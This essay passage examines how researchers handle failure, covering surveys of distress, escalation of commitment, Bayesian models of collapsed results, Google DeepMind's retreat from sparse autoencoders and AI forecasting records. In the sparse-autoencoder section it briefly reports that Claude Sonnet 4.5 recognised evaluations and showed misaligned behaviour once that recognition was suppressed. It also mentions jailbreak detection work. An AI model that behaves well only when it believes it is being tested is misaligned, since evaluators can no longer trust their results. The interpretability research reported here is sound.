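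The two studies also seem to conflict over whether distress obstructs learning, as Warnecke noticed. Time spent thinking about a failure may produce both the lessons and the distress, which would explain the conflict. Scientists who dwelt on a failure reported more learning and, later, worse feelings. Engineers on slow projects had months to think about what was going wrong, and were miserable for much of that time. Engineers on quick projects were not distressed, but they had no time to think, and one regretted being unable to record what he had learned before starting the next job.

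If this explanation is right, a laboratory could learn from a failed project without the creeping death by stopping it promptly and giving the team a week or two to work out what had happened before assigning them to anything else. Neither study tested this, but it would be easy to try.

### Results that will not reproduce

A project can fail because it was too expensive or too late, even if all its results were sound. The closest equivalent to the collapse of an apparent breakthrough that has been studied is a failure to reproduce an experiment's result. For *Experience of irreproducibility as a risk factor for poor mental health* (2023), Lubega, Anderson and Nelson surveyed biomedical doctoral students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Of the 80 who responded, 84 per cent had at some point failed to reproduce a result of their own, 70 per cent a colleague's and 58 per cent a published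 one.

The researchers then interviewed 37 of the students about 42 such experiences and sorted their emotional responses:

| Main response | Share of experiences |
|---|---|
| Self-doubt or loss of confidence | 29% |
| Annoyance or frustration | 26% |
| Equanimity | 21% |
| Depression or loss of motivation | 17% |
| Anxiety or panic | 7% |

In 24 per cent of the experiences, the reaction was strong enough to interfere with sleep, eating, work or relationships. One student came close to leaving graduate school. Another began to assume that experiments would not work, became less productive as a result, and described this as a vicious cycle.

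The calm students were neither surprised nor troubled when a result failed to reproduce. Some had already succeeded in other projects, so they felt less pressure to publish this one. Others believed any result was worth having if the methods were rigorous. None had a reaction that disrupted daily life. But these students account for only about nine experiences, and the study cannot show whether their attitude kept them calm or whether calm people find that attitude easier to hold.

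Students said that early failures affected them more, because they trusted the literature and had little evidence of their own ability. One student who had trouble near the end of the degree was less worried, because the supervising committee already knew the student could make other experiments work.

Experienced students take a failed replication more calmly than beginners partly because they correctly judge that the fault is probably not their own. Suppose that two students each think a published result has an even chance of being real. If it is real, a beginner who repeats the experiment will reproduce it 60 per cent of the time and an experienced student 90 per cent. If it is false, either will seem to reproduce it 5 per cent of the time. After one failed attempt, the beginner should still give the result about a 30 per cent chance of being real, while the experienced student should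 give it only about 10 per cent.

The beginner can reach the same conclusion by trying again, as long as she doesn't repeat the same mistake, such as using the wrong chemical. After three independent failures, she should give the result a 7 per cent chance.

Students often took a long time to suspect the original result. In the 22 experiences where the researchers could trace how a student's explanation changed, 82 per cent of students had at first blamed their own mistakes or lack of skill. By the time of the interview, almost none still did, and their most common conclusion was that the original result was wrong. Lubega and colleagues suggest that the early self-blame is distorted thinking that can trigger or prolong anxiety and depression. Self-blame also delays the correction of false findings.

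It is still sensible to check one's own work first, as they acknowledge, because a mistake there is often quick to find. The students' later explanations also call for some caution, since nobody verified them. People looking back on a failure may prefer an explanation that doesn't blame them, like the students in the last section who blamed late work on outside causes.

Supervisors could shorten or prolong the self-blame. One student's supervisor said she trusted the new result, which the student took as confirmation of her own skill as a researcher. Another supervisor kept suggesting that the student had left ethanol in the sample, though the student said this had never been the cause.

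Finding the cause of a failure seems to affect how people feel afterwards as well as what they learn. Students judged that 53 per cent of the experiences had no strong lasting effect, 31 per cent a negative one and 17 per cent a positive one. Those who gave up a line of research without finding the cause reported worse effects than those who believed they had found it. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is only a suggestion for further study.

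These percentages do not show how scientists in general respond to failure. The students had secure funding and lower rates of probable depression than doctoral students nationally, so the study may understate the harm. But the interviewers asked students with several experiences to focus on the one that had affected them most, which would overstate it. Only about a quarter of the experiences involved the student's own earlier result. The rest began with someone else's claim, and it is probably easier to lose faith in another person's finding than to discover that one's own breakthrough was an error.

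### Distress at AI laboratories

There seems to be no controlled study of how AI researchers feel after a result fails to hold up. The available evidence is journalism about stress at AI laboratories, much of it published in 2026, and most of that stress has other causes.

Kommersant's *AI company employees complain of stress from psychological pressure* summarises a September *Financial Times* report on people who build and test advanced AI systems. Several employees of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, had taken sick leave because of stress. The report attributes low morale and burnout there to tight schedules for testing unreleased models and worry about how fast the technology is spreading and improving. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had complained publicly of similar problems. A former employee of the institute said that believing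 you work on the most important problem in the world can create a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture.

According to Babel, a Ukrainian news site that also summarised the report, the institute's specialists in cybersecurity and biochemistry were especially worried by the latest jump in models' abilities. One concern was that AI could help create viruses unlike any in nature. People with this fear are distressed by AI's success, so they might even be relieved when a promising result doesn't hold up.

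The same fear has led people to resign. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 9 September over concerns that AI could cause human extinction. His decision doesn't show how he would have reacted to a failed experiment.

Hieu Pham, who had worked at xAI before OpenAI, said he left OpenAI because of overwork. In the post quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘I am burnt out’*, he was proud of having helped to create "extremely intelligent entities", but wrote that the intensive work had harmed him. He used to scoff at the idea of deteriorating mental health, but now called it "real, miserable, scary, and dangerous". He had earlier posted that he felt an existential threat from AI, so overwork may not have been the only cause of his distress, but he did not mention failed research.

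TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) summarises BBC interviews in which some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic said that major development pushes could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week, or almost 13 hours a day without a day off. A former technical employee of OpenAI described working at least 70 hours most weeks, with regular "crisis meetings" and harsh performance reviews that could lead to sudden dismissal. Neither company responded to the BBC. These accounts come from a few people and do not show how common such weeks are.

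Distress from failed work, from overwork and from fear that AI will do harm should follow different patterns. If failed work is the cause, people should feel worse after a bad result and better after a good one. Distress from overwork should ease with rest, whatever the results. Fear of harm should grow as the systems improve, and rest will not remove its cause. The accounts from 2026 mostly fit overwork and fear of harm, and nobody in them blames a failed experiment. They are therefore weak evidence about how failure affects AI researchers.

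Publicly reported resignations over other concerns are weak evidence that failure does not affect researchers, because a resignation over human extinction makes the news, while a researcher who loses confidence after a bad retest probably tells a few friends. Failure can also add to other pressures. Where poor reviews lead to sudden dismissal, a failed project threatens someone's job as well as their pride. Someone working 90 hours a week has little time to think about a failure or to take their mind off it, and the German survey suggests that people benefit from doing both.

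AI research may be easier on people than biology in one respect. A small experiment can take days instead of a year and a half, so a researcher loses less when it fails and can start another the next morning. Such failures resemble the projects that ended quickly at the German company, where most engineers felt fine and learned little. A training run that occupies a large team for months is closer to the slow projects. Both comparisons are guesses, but a laboratory could test them fairly easily by asking researchers how they feel and what they believe about a result before an independent check, and again a day and a month afterwards. It could then compare the responses for results that passed and results that failed, without relying on memories of old disappointments.

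## Deciding whether to continue after a failure

A researcher whose result has not held up must decide whether to keep working on the approach. Persistence can succeed, as it did for those who stayed with neural networks through decades of disappointment. It can also be escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because one chose it or has already invested in it. To tell which it is, the researcher has to ask what further work is likely to achieve, what resources it will take, and what else the same people could do with the time.

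### Staw's investment experiment

The classic experiment on escalation is by Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. He asked 240 business students to play an executive at a company with two struggling divisions. Half of them chose which division should receive $10 million for research and development. They then read how it had performed over the next five years, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. The other students made only the second decision, after reading that a different executive had made the first. This is how much the students gave, on average, to the division that had received the first investment:

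| | That division then did well | That division then did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The student had chosen it | $9 million | $13 million |
| Another executive had chosen it | $8 million | $9 million |

Giving more money to a division in trouble can be reasonable, since the money might rescue it. But both groups in the right-hand column read the same bad news, so the division's prospects cannot explain the $4 million difference between them. Staw proposed that people invest more to justify their own earlier choice.

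The students were role-playing with imaginary money, and the result has not replicated well. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a failed attempt in 2021 and one with mixed results in 2022. The experiment is therefore more useful for illustrating escalation than for measuring how strong it usually is.

Committing more after a failure is tempting partly because it sometimes works. Staw (1981), in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, pointed out that people can often recover a loss by committing more to the same course, and that this can lead to a cycle of growing commitment. In AI research, a team whose small training run has failed can nearly always argue that a larger one might succeed.

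Past investment is relevant when it changes what the remaining work requires or how likely that work is to succeed. Suppose that a team planned to spend twelve months on a new training method and has spent nine. A rival method of equal value would take eight months from the start. A team starting today should choose the rival, but this team should finish, because it has only three months left. If a failed test then shows that the remaining work will take ten months, the team should switch. The nine months already spent are the same in both cases and matter only for what they produced, such as code, data, skills and knowledge of what doesn't work. One way to check for escalation of commitment is to ask whether a newcomer who inherited all of this, but had not chosen the project, would continue.

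### How to read a collapsed success

The newcomer would also want to know how likely the approach is to work. A promising result that later fails to hold up can feel like progress, because for a while the goal seemed close. Whether it is encouraging depends on whether approaches that eventually work produce such results more often than approaches that don't.

Suppose an approach has a 50 per cent chance of being workable. Workable approaches show a promising sign in 20 per cent of months, and unworkable ones in 10 per cent. When the team checks a sign, it passes 80 per cent of the time if the approach is workable and 5 per cent if not. A workable approach therefore produces a sign that fails the check in 4 per cent of months (20 per cent of 20 per cent), and an unworkable one in 9.5 per cent (95 per cent of 10 per cent). The likelihood ratio is the first figure divided by the second.

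| What the team sees | Probability if workable | Probability if unworkable | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the approach is workable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month without a sign | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | 47% |
| Six months without a sign | 26% | 53% | 0.49 | 33% |
| A sign, not yet checked | 20% | 10% | 2 | 67% |
| A sign that collapses | 4% | 9.5% | 0.42 | 30% |
| A sign that survives | 16% | 0.5% | 32 | 97% |

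Under these assumptions, one collapsed sign should lower the team's estimate slightly more than six months without any sign. The estimate should rise from 50 to 67 per cent when the sign appears, then fall to 30 per cent when it collapses. A team that returns to 50 per cent has ignored the episode, and a team that stays above 50 per cent is still counting a sign it knows to be false.

Under different assumptions, a collapsed sign is good news. If workable approaches showed signs in 60 per cent of months, with everything else unchanged, they would produce a collapsed sign in 12 per cent of months, compared with 9.5 per cent for unworkable ones. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.3, so a collapse would raise the chance that the approach is workable from 50 to 56 per cent. These assumptions might describe a field in which good ideas produce results early but usually need several repairs.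 In such a field, six months without a sign would lower the chance to less than 1 per cent.

How a sign collapses can also matter. Suppose, under the original assumptions, that half of the collapsed signs from workable approaches leave a small gain that holds up, compared with a tenth of those from unworkable ones. Such near misses then occur in 2 per cent of months for workable approaches and 0.95 per cent for unworkable ones. A near miss raises the chance that the approach is workable to 68 per cent, while a collapse that leaves nothing lowers it to 19 per cent. So it is worth finding out whether a gain of 15 points shrank to 2 or to 0 before deciding what the failure means.

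A team can have good reason to continue even when the chance of success is low, depending on how much time a success would save and how long it takes to find out. If a workable approach would save the laboratory 20 months of work and has a 30 per cent chance of success, the average saving is six months. Finding out whether it works takes four months, so the team should probably go on. At 15 per cent the average saving is only three months, and the team should stop.

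### Near misses in gambling

People can want to continue after a near miss even when it carries no information. In a 2009 experiment, the psychologist Luke Clark and colleagues gave volunteers a simplified slot machine with two reels. The player won if the second reel stopped at the picture selected on the first, and a near miss was a stop one place away. The reel stopped at random, so a near miss did not change the chance of winning the next spin. Players found near misses less pleasant than complete misses, yet they reported a stronger wish to continue after them. Near misses had this effect on the wish to continue only when players had selected the picture themselves. Later experiments that measured how long people kept playing have had mixed results.

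A near miss in research can carry real information, unlike one on a slot machine. But the urge to continue is a poor guide to that information, because people also feel it when a near miss carries none. The urge may also be strongest in the person who chose the project, if the effect of choosing the picture on a slot machine carries over to research.

### When repeated failure leads to improvement

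Teams change what they do between attempts, but the discussion so far has assumed that an approach is either workable or not and that the team can only find out which. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) models these changes mathematically. In the model, an attempt consists of many independent parts, such as the budget, data plan and preliminary results in a grant application. Each part has a score between 0 and 1. For the next attempt, a person either reuses the best version of a part from the last *k* attempts or writes a new one, which gets a random score.

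If the best remembered version scores *b*, people write a new one with probability (1 − *b*)ᵅ. They are less likely to replace a version with a higher score, and α controls how strongly the score affects them. With a best score of 0.9, the probability of a rewrite is 10 per cent if α is 1 and 32 per cent if α is 0.5, so people with a low α are more likely to rewrite parts that are already good.

The model's main result is that attempts keep improving only if *k* is greater than 1/α. Below that threshold, quality rises a little over the first few attempts and then stalls. An example with α at 0.5, where the threshold is 2, helps to explain why. A version of one part that scores 0.99 is in the top 1 per cent, so replacing it with one as good would take about 100 new versions. While that version is in memory, the person rewrites the part in 10 per cent of attempts. The new version is nearly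 always worse, but the good one is lost only after *k* rewrites in a row.

| Attempts remembered (*k*) | How long the good version lasts, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 attempts |
| 2 | 110 attempts |
| 3 | 1,110 attempts |

In the model, someone who remembers only the last attempt loses good versions about ten times faster than they find new ones. Someone who remembers three attempts keeps good versions much longer than it takes to find them, so good parts accumulate. Remembering many more failures does not help much, because the long-run rate of improvement stops rising once *k*, the number of attempts remembered, is about one above the threshold. People who stall do more work than the others, much of it replacing things that were fine.

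Yin and colleagues tested the model on 776,721 applications by 139,091 investigators for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health, from 1985 to 2015. They also used records of start-ups and terrorist attacks. They compared investigators who eventually won a grant with those who had not succeeded and whose last failure was at least five years old. The two groups had failed about equally often, and among people with many failures, their first applications had scored about the same. But the eventual winners took less and less time between attempts, while the others did not speed up. This difference was already detectable at the second failure.

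The evidence that the winners' applications also improved is less consistent. Scores clearly rose between the first application and the last one before success. Between the first and the second, the gain had a *p*-value of 0.093, which means chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 9 per cent of the time. The data do not record which parts people reused. Faster resubmission fits the model, but encouraging reviews could also explain it, because people hurry to resubmit an application that nearly succeeded.

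Whether any of this applies to AI research is uncertain. Grant applicants know that success is possible because some of them win every year, but a method for training or interpreting a network may never work, however well a team refines it. In the model, people also know exactly how good each part is. In a laboratory, the best-looking version may have scored well because of luck or a bug, and a team that reuses it will repeat the error in every later attempt. The parts of an experiment also depend on one another more than a budget and a data plan do. The advice not to discard everything after a failure probably still applies, because the data and scoring code may be sound even if the idea was not.

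### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

A recent decision about a method for interpreting neural networks illustrates most of these questions. When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. Researchers want to know which concepts these numbers represent, but a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common hypothesis is that the network stores more concepts than it has neurons, each as a direction in the space of activations, and that only a few are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed to recover those directions. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called latents, and rebuilds each set of activations as a weighted sum of a few of them. It is trained to rebuild the activations accurately while using few latents.

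Early results were exciting. In 2023 researchers found latents in small models that responded to DNA sequences or legal language, and others soon trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. If the latents were the concepts that a model really uses, researchers could in principle use them to follow its reasoning and detect any plan to deceive. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind made training larger SAEs and doing basic research on SAEs its two main goals.

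Nobody had a list of a model's true concepts to compare the latents with, so researchers mostly measured how accurately an SAE rebuilt the activations for a given number of latents. Google DeepMind's team later judged, in its retrospective *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), that it had learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs would deliver what it hoped for, although it had improved such measures.

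The team then chose a practical test, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described in a 2025 post. They tried to detect prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction in the activations from labelled examples. The team expected the probe to do well on familiar prompts, but thought that a classifier using only a few SAE latents might do better on unfamiliar ones, because it would have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns. So the team tested both classifiers on new datasets and new jailbreaks, wordings meant to get round a model's safety rules.

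The linear probe scored 0.999 even on the new prompts, where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one. The best single latent did much worse. Classifiers with about 20 latents matched the probe on familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by looking for question marks. Smith and colleagues removed this and similar clues before the comparison, which also helped the linear probe. They acknowledged that this slightly favoured the baseline, but thought they could have found the clues without SAEs.

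In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) separately compared SAE classifiers with simple methods on many datasets. SAEs did better on some, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. Kantamneni and Engels wrote in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results for SAEs", and that each time the advantage disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They found this discouraging because they had wanted SAEs to win. Their conclusions were substantially more negative than in a post a few months earlier.

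Google DeepMind's team gave basic SAE research lower priority, though it kept SAEs as a tool. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own result was disheartening but not enough to justify the change, and that "no individual negative result is a strong update". They were convinced by the pattern across studies, in which other groups had reported failures in removing knowledge from models and in steering their behaviour, and the few clear successes mostly involved simple concepts or artificial settings.

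Suppose, using invented numbers, that a method that would transform the field beats a strong baseline on half of such tasks, and a modestly useful method does so on a tenth. If a new method is equally likely to be either kind, one failure lowers the chance that it is transformative only to 36 per cent, while four independent failures lower it to 9 per cent. Failures that share a cause, such as badly trained SAEs, count for less, and the team admitted that fundamental flaws are very hard to distinguish from fixable ones.

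One commenter objected that the test was unfair because the probe was given labels for harmful intent, a human concept, whereas an SAE has to find the model's own concepts without labels, and these might be close to ours but not the same. The commenter thought a better test would be to predict what the model does next, such as whether it will refuse a request. This objection weakens the evidence against SAEs as a description of a model's concepts. It matters less to someone who wants to detect harmful prompts, because the probe already does that. Another commenter had never expected SAEs to explain a model completely and so had less to revise, but agreed that people who had hoped for this should change their minds considerably.

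By December 2025 Google DeepMind's team had moved away from the wider goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supported the change with an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual tests, apparently because it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers weakened this recognition by subtracting a direction from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They had obtained the direction from one pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not provide a better one. The DeepMind team wrote that a year earlier it would certainly have predicted that SAEs would make such a task easier.

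In the same retrospective, the team credited SAEs and related methods with real discoveries, including signs that models represent whether they know facts about a person or place. The team thought SAEs were good at finding things nobody was looking for, while simpler methods did better once researchers knew what they wanted to find. It mentioned an exception, a study in which SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information, though not on purely English data.

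The strongest published case for continuing, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), defended the goal more than the method. Gao argued that a safety technique is more likely to keep working on future systems if people understand why it works. He also thought the field could measure its progress. In 2022 researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour of a language model. His group had since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in new models that it had trained to be easy to interpret. He conceded that every existing technique still scored zero on the strictest tests. A critic replied that models contain so much of the world's detail that no person could ever fully understand one.

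Gao and the Google DeepMind team could both be right to pursue their own work. In a field with several groups, some can pursue long shots, and each group has to judge whether its own next year would be better spent elsewhere. When one method disappoints, that is only limited evidence against the goal, because other methods may reach it.

Work published in 2026 has mostly supported the decision about SAEs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 features, so the true features were known, unlike in a real model. In the more realistic of two versions, where some features were much rarer than others, four types of SAE captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43 per cent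 in that version and almost all of the features when they were equally common, so the problem depends partly on the SAE's design.

They then trained SAEs on real language models with one component fixed at random values or kept close to them. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on a standard measure of interpretability, where full SAEs scored 0.90, and 0.73 on a test of editing a model's knowledge, where full SAEs scored 0.72. If an SAE with largely random directions does nearly as well, a high score has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is hardly evidence that the SAE has found a model's real concepts. Some of the results that had encouraged the field were apparently weak evidence for this reason. The experiments do not show that trained SAEs find nothing, and they did not test open-ended discovery, for which the team still recommended SAEs.

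### Stopping rules and their cost

For exploratory work, the Google DeepMind team recommends setting a time limit in advance, then looking for an objective task on which the new insight makes a difference. If the project finds none, it may have one extension, also of fixed length. The team often aims for two weeks, which it calls aggressive, but says the ideal length varies. It also suggests discussing the decision with someone outside the project. This fits Staw's finding that people who had not made the first choice invested less in a failing division. When psychologists compared ways to reduce escalation, setting a minimum target beforehand was among the most effective.

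Setting a stopping rule in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result, but the rule will also end some projects that would have succeeded. The approach in the earlier example gives an estimate of how many. Suppose the team stops unless a promising sign has survived a check by the deadline.

| Deadline | Workable approaches abandoned | Unworkable approaches abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 92% | nearly 100% |
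| Six months | 35% | 97% |
| Twelve months | 12% | 94% |

A two-week limit would make the team abandon most workable approaches here, because even a workable approach produces a sign that survives only about once in six months. The same limit is sensible when experiments take an hour and a good idea usually shows results within days. Extending the deadline from six months to twelve saves about a quarter of the workable approaches, but the team then spends up to six more months on nearly all the unworkable ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many ideas are workable and how valuable they are. The team accepts that some research, such as work on new network designs, needs longer periods.

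Google DeepMind's team also describes a project that its own rule might have ended too early. The project, supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, began with a vague question: what is a chatbot's "Assistant" character? The researchers tried things for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to the character. This later led to measurable tasks. Google DeepMind's team thinks Lindsey's group can work with looser limits because it has unusual access to new models and good judgement about what to pursue. That may be true, but most researchers probably believe their own judgement is good, so that belief may not be a sound reason to loosen the limits.

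A critic of the retrospective objected more broadly that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their work would be good for. The team agrees that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries and that some researchers should do it, but believes researchers more often persist too long than stop too soon. Nobody has measured this, and it would be hard to, because researchers rarely learn whether an abandoned project would have worked.

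A laboratory can limit the damage by deciding, when it stops, what would make it start again. Smith and colleagues said they might return to SAEs if they found an especially important and tractable question, or if others made significant progress on the method's main flaws. These conditions are too vague to judge whether they have been met. It would be easier to apply a condition such as "We will look again if an SAE beats a tuned linear probe on three tasks that we did not choose", which a colleague who never worked on the project could check once a year.

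## Disbelief after repeated disappointment

People who have seen several promised breakthroughs fail usually trust the next announcement less, which is reasonable up to a point. They over-correct if they discount new evidence of progress too heavily because earlier claims failed. Like overconfidence, over-correction is a calibration error, but it gets less attention because sceptics who turn out to be wrong have seldom published anything they need to withdraw.

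### How much a bad record should count

A source's poor record is a good reason to give less weight to its next claim, but not to evidence from someone else. Suppose a laboratory announces that a new model can do a certain task. A careful laboratory makes such announcements in 90 per cent of cases where the claim is true and 5 per cent of cases where it is false, so its announcement has a likelihood ratio of 18. A careless laboratory announces just as many of the true claims but 45 per cent of the false ones, which reduces the ratio to 2. If outsiders then run a test that passes 95 per cent of true claims and 1 per cent of false ones, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 95, whichever laboratory made the claim.

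| | Belief after the announcement | Belief after the model passes the outside test |
|---|---|---|
| Careful laboratory | 67% | 99% |
| Careless laboratory | 18% | 95% |
| Careless laboratory, and the reader distrusts the test too | 18% | 31% |

In the bottom row, the reader gives the outside test a ratio of only 2, as if it were one more announcement from the careless laboratory. The reader's scepticism was warranted at 18 per cent, but rising only to 31 per cent after the model has passed is over-correction.

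Evidence is rarely fully independent of the laboratory whose result is being tested. If the laboratory chose which results outsiders could test, or wrote the test itself, its record of past claims still matters to some extent. Readers can also apply a bad record too widely, for example by doubting one company's result because another company made a false claim.

People can also doubt what a success means. Once a program can do something, people often stop regarding the task as a sign of intelligence. This is known as the AI effect. Pamela McCorduck described it in her history of the field, *Machines Who Think*, and a popular version is that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Unlike someone who over-corrects and doubts that a machine can play chess well, someone influenced by the AI effect accepts that the machine won but decides that chess never required intelligence.

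That change of mind can be reasonable, since Deep Blue showed that a narrow method could master chess. It is more suspicious when someone changes their mind after every success and never says in advance what would count. The same person can make both mistakes, first denying that a program will ever prove a difficult theorem and then calling the proof mere search.

### Early forecasts and the silence after 1973

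People can remember a record of failure as worse than it was. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many old predictions to their original sources for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He found that hype about AI did peak between 1956 and 1973, but people commonly exaggerate how much hype there was in some of the best-known examples.

Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can. But in the same passage he expected people to keep their greatest advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on meeting face to face. It is therefore unclear whether he meant human-level AI.

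Marvin Minsky probably never made one of the forecasts attributed to him. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. The journalist also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that a Stanford robot could travel about the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said he had believed an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of him endorsing that range is from 1981. Minsky's real forecasts from the 1960s were still optimistic.

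The famous forecasts were also more optimistic than most expert opinion, at least by the end of the period, so judging the field by them is misleading. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27 per cent expected adult human-level intelligence in computers within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50 years. The largest group was right, since no such system existed in 2022. Most early AI papers gave no timetable, and Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who doubted rapid progress may have had less reason to write about it.

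After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the failure of earlier optimism. A collection of published forecasts contains only three from 1971 to 1992, by two people, and all three extrapolated from the growth of computing power. Muehlhauser knew of no further expert survey on the question until 2005. He warns that the collection is not very diverse, so other forecasts from those years may exist.

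This silence is hard to call an over-correction, because human-level AI did not arrive in the medium term. Someone who dismissed the idea in 1975 was right for several decades. The habit becomes a problem if it continues after the evidence stops supporting it, and researchers who make almost no forecasts have few ways to notice when that happens.

### Forecasts that were too low or too high

More recent forecasts are easier to score, because many concern a particular benchmark on a particular date. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, set up a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for June of each of the next four years. One was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, on which the best score was then 6.9 per cent. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that the forecasters had expected 12.7 per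 cent by June 2022 and the result was 50.3 per cent. Their forecast for MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, was also well below the result, but they somewhat overestimated progress in recognising images altered to fool the program.

The forecast for MATH was far too low only because a result of 50.3 per cent came out on the day the forecasts fell due, raising the record from about 7 per cent. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the same forecast would have been too high. Forecasts that Steinhardt commissioned separately from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, are better evidence of underestimation. Samotsvety had given only about a one in four chance of a score that high by 2026.

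Some forecasters corrected quickly. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) found that his own new predictions and those of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were close to the results for June 2023. Predictions by superforecasters, people with an excellent record on general questions, were still too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both experts and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament underestimated progress on three benchmarks, and that superforecasters underestimated it more than experts did.

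The same institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, and in late 2025 it asked them about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

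But the benchmark's problems change over time, and GPT-5.2 got its score on the set for the third quarter of 2025. Later sets could be harder, although the institute will count the result as at least 33 per cent regardless. According to a reader's comment on the post, the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total, and only two of GPT-5.2's five had never been solved by any model. Five out of 15 is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 62 per cent. The forecast for 2030 was almost certainly too low, but by how much is uncertain.

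People who expect rapid progress have made more accurate forecasts on some questions. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, analyses a survey of 421 people who predicted a year ahead. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

| Prediction for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
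|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
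| Americans who name computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Even this unusually optimistic group underestimated revenue by almost half. However, respondents who expected human-level machines later than 2030 forecast about as accurately as the rest, so belief in an early date does not explain why the benchmark forecasts were good.

Other predictions were too fast. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described how AI might take over AI research within about two years. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that pace, a development predicted to take a year would take about 18 months. In a reply to a reader, the group also acknowledged that, before METR's trial with programmers came out, it had overestimated how much AI was speeding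 up work in early 2025.

Some individuals' predictions have been further off. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* grades this as mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60 per cent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. None of them did, but another OpenAI model produced its Navier–Stokes proof about eight months after his deadline.

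The AI Futures Project has since revised its dates in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. A few months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had moved his median date for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again. A forecaster who had over-corrected would have moved the date later after the first disappointment and left it there.

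Forecasts can be too low for reasons other than over-correction for past disappointments. Among respondents who explained their low forecasts for Cybench, some had not extrapolated the trend, and others thought that laboratories would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking. Nobody seems to have measured how many low forecasts come from memories of earlier hype.

### The Erdős problems

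The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems, from famous ones to some that hardly anyone had tried. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues them on a website, where "open" means only that Bloom does not know of a solution.

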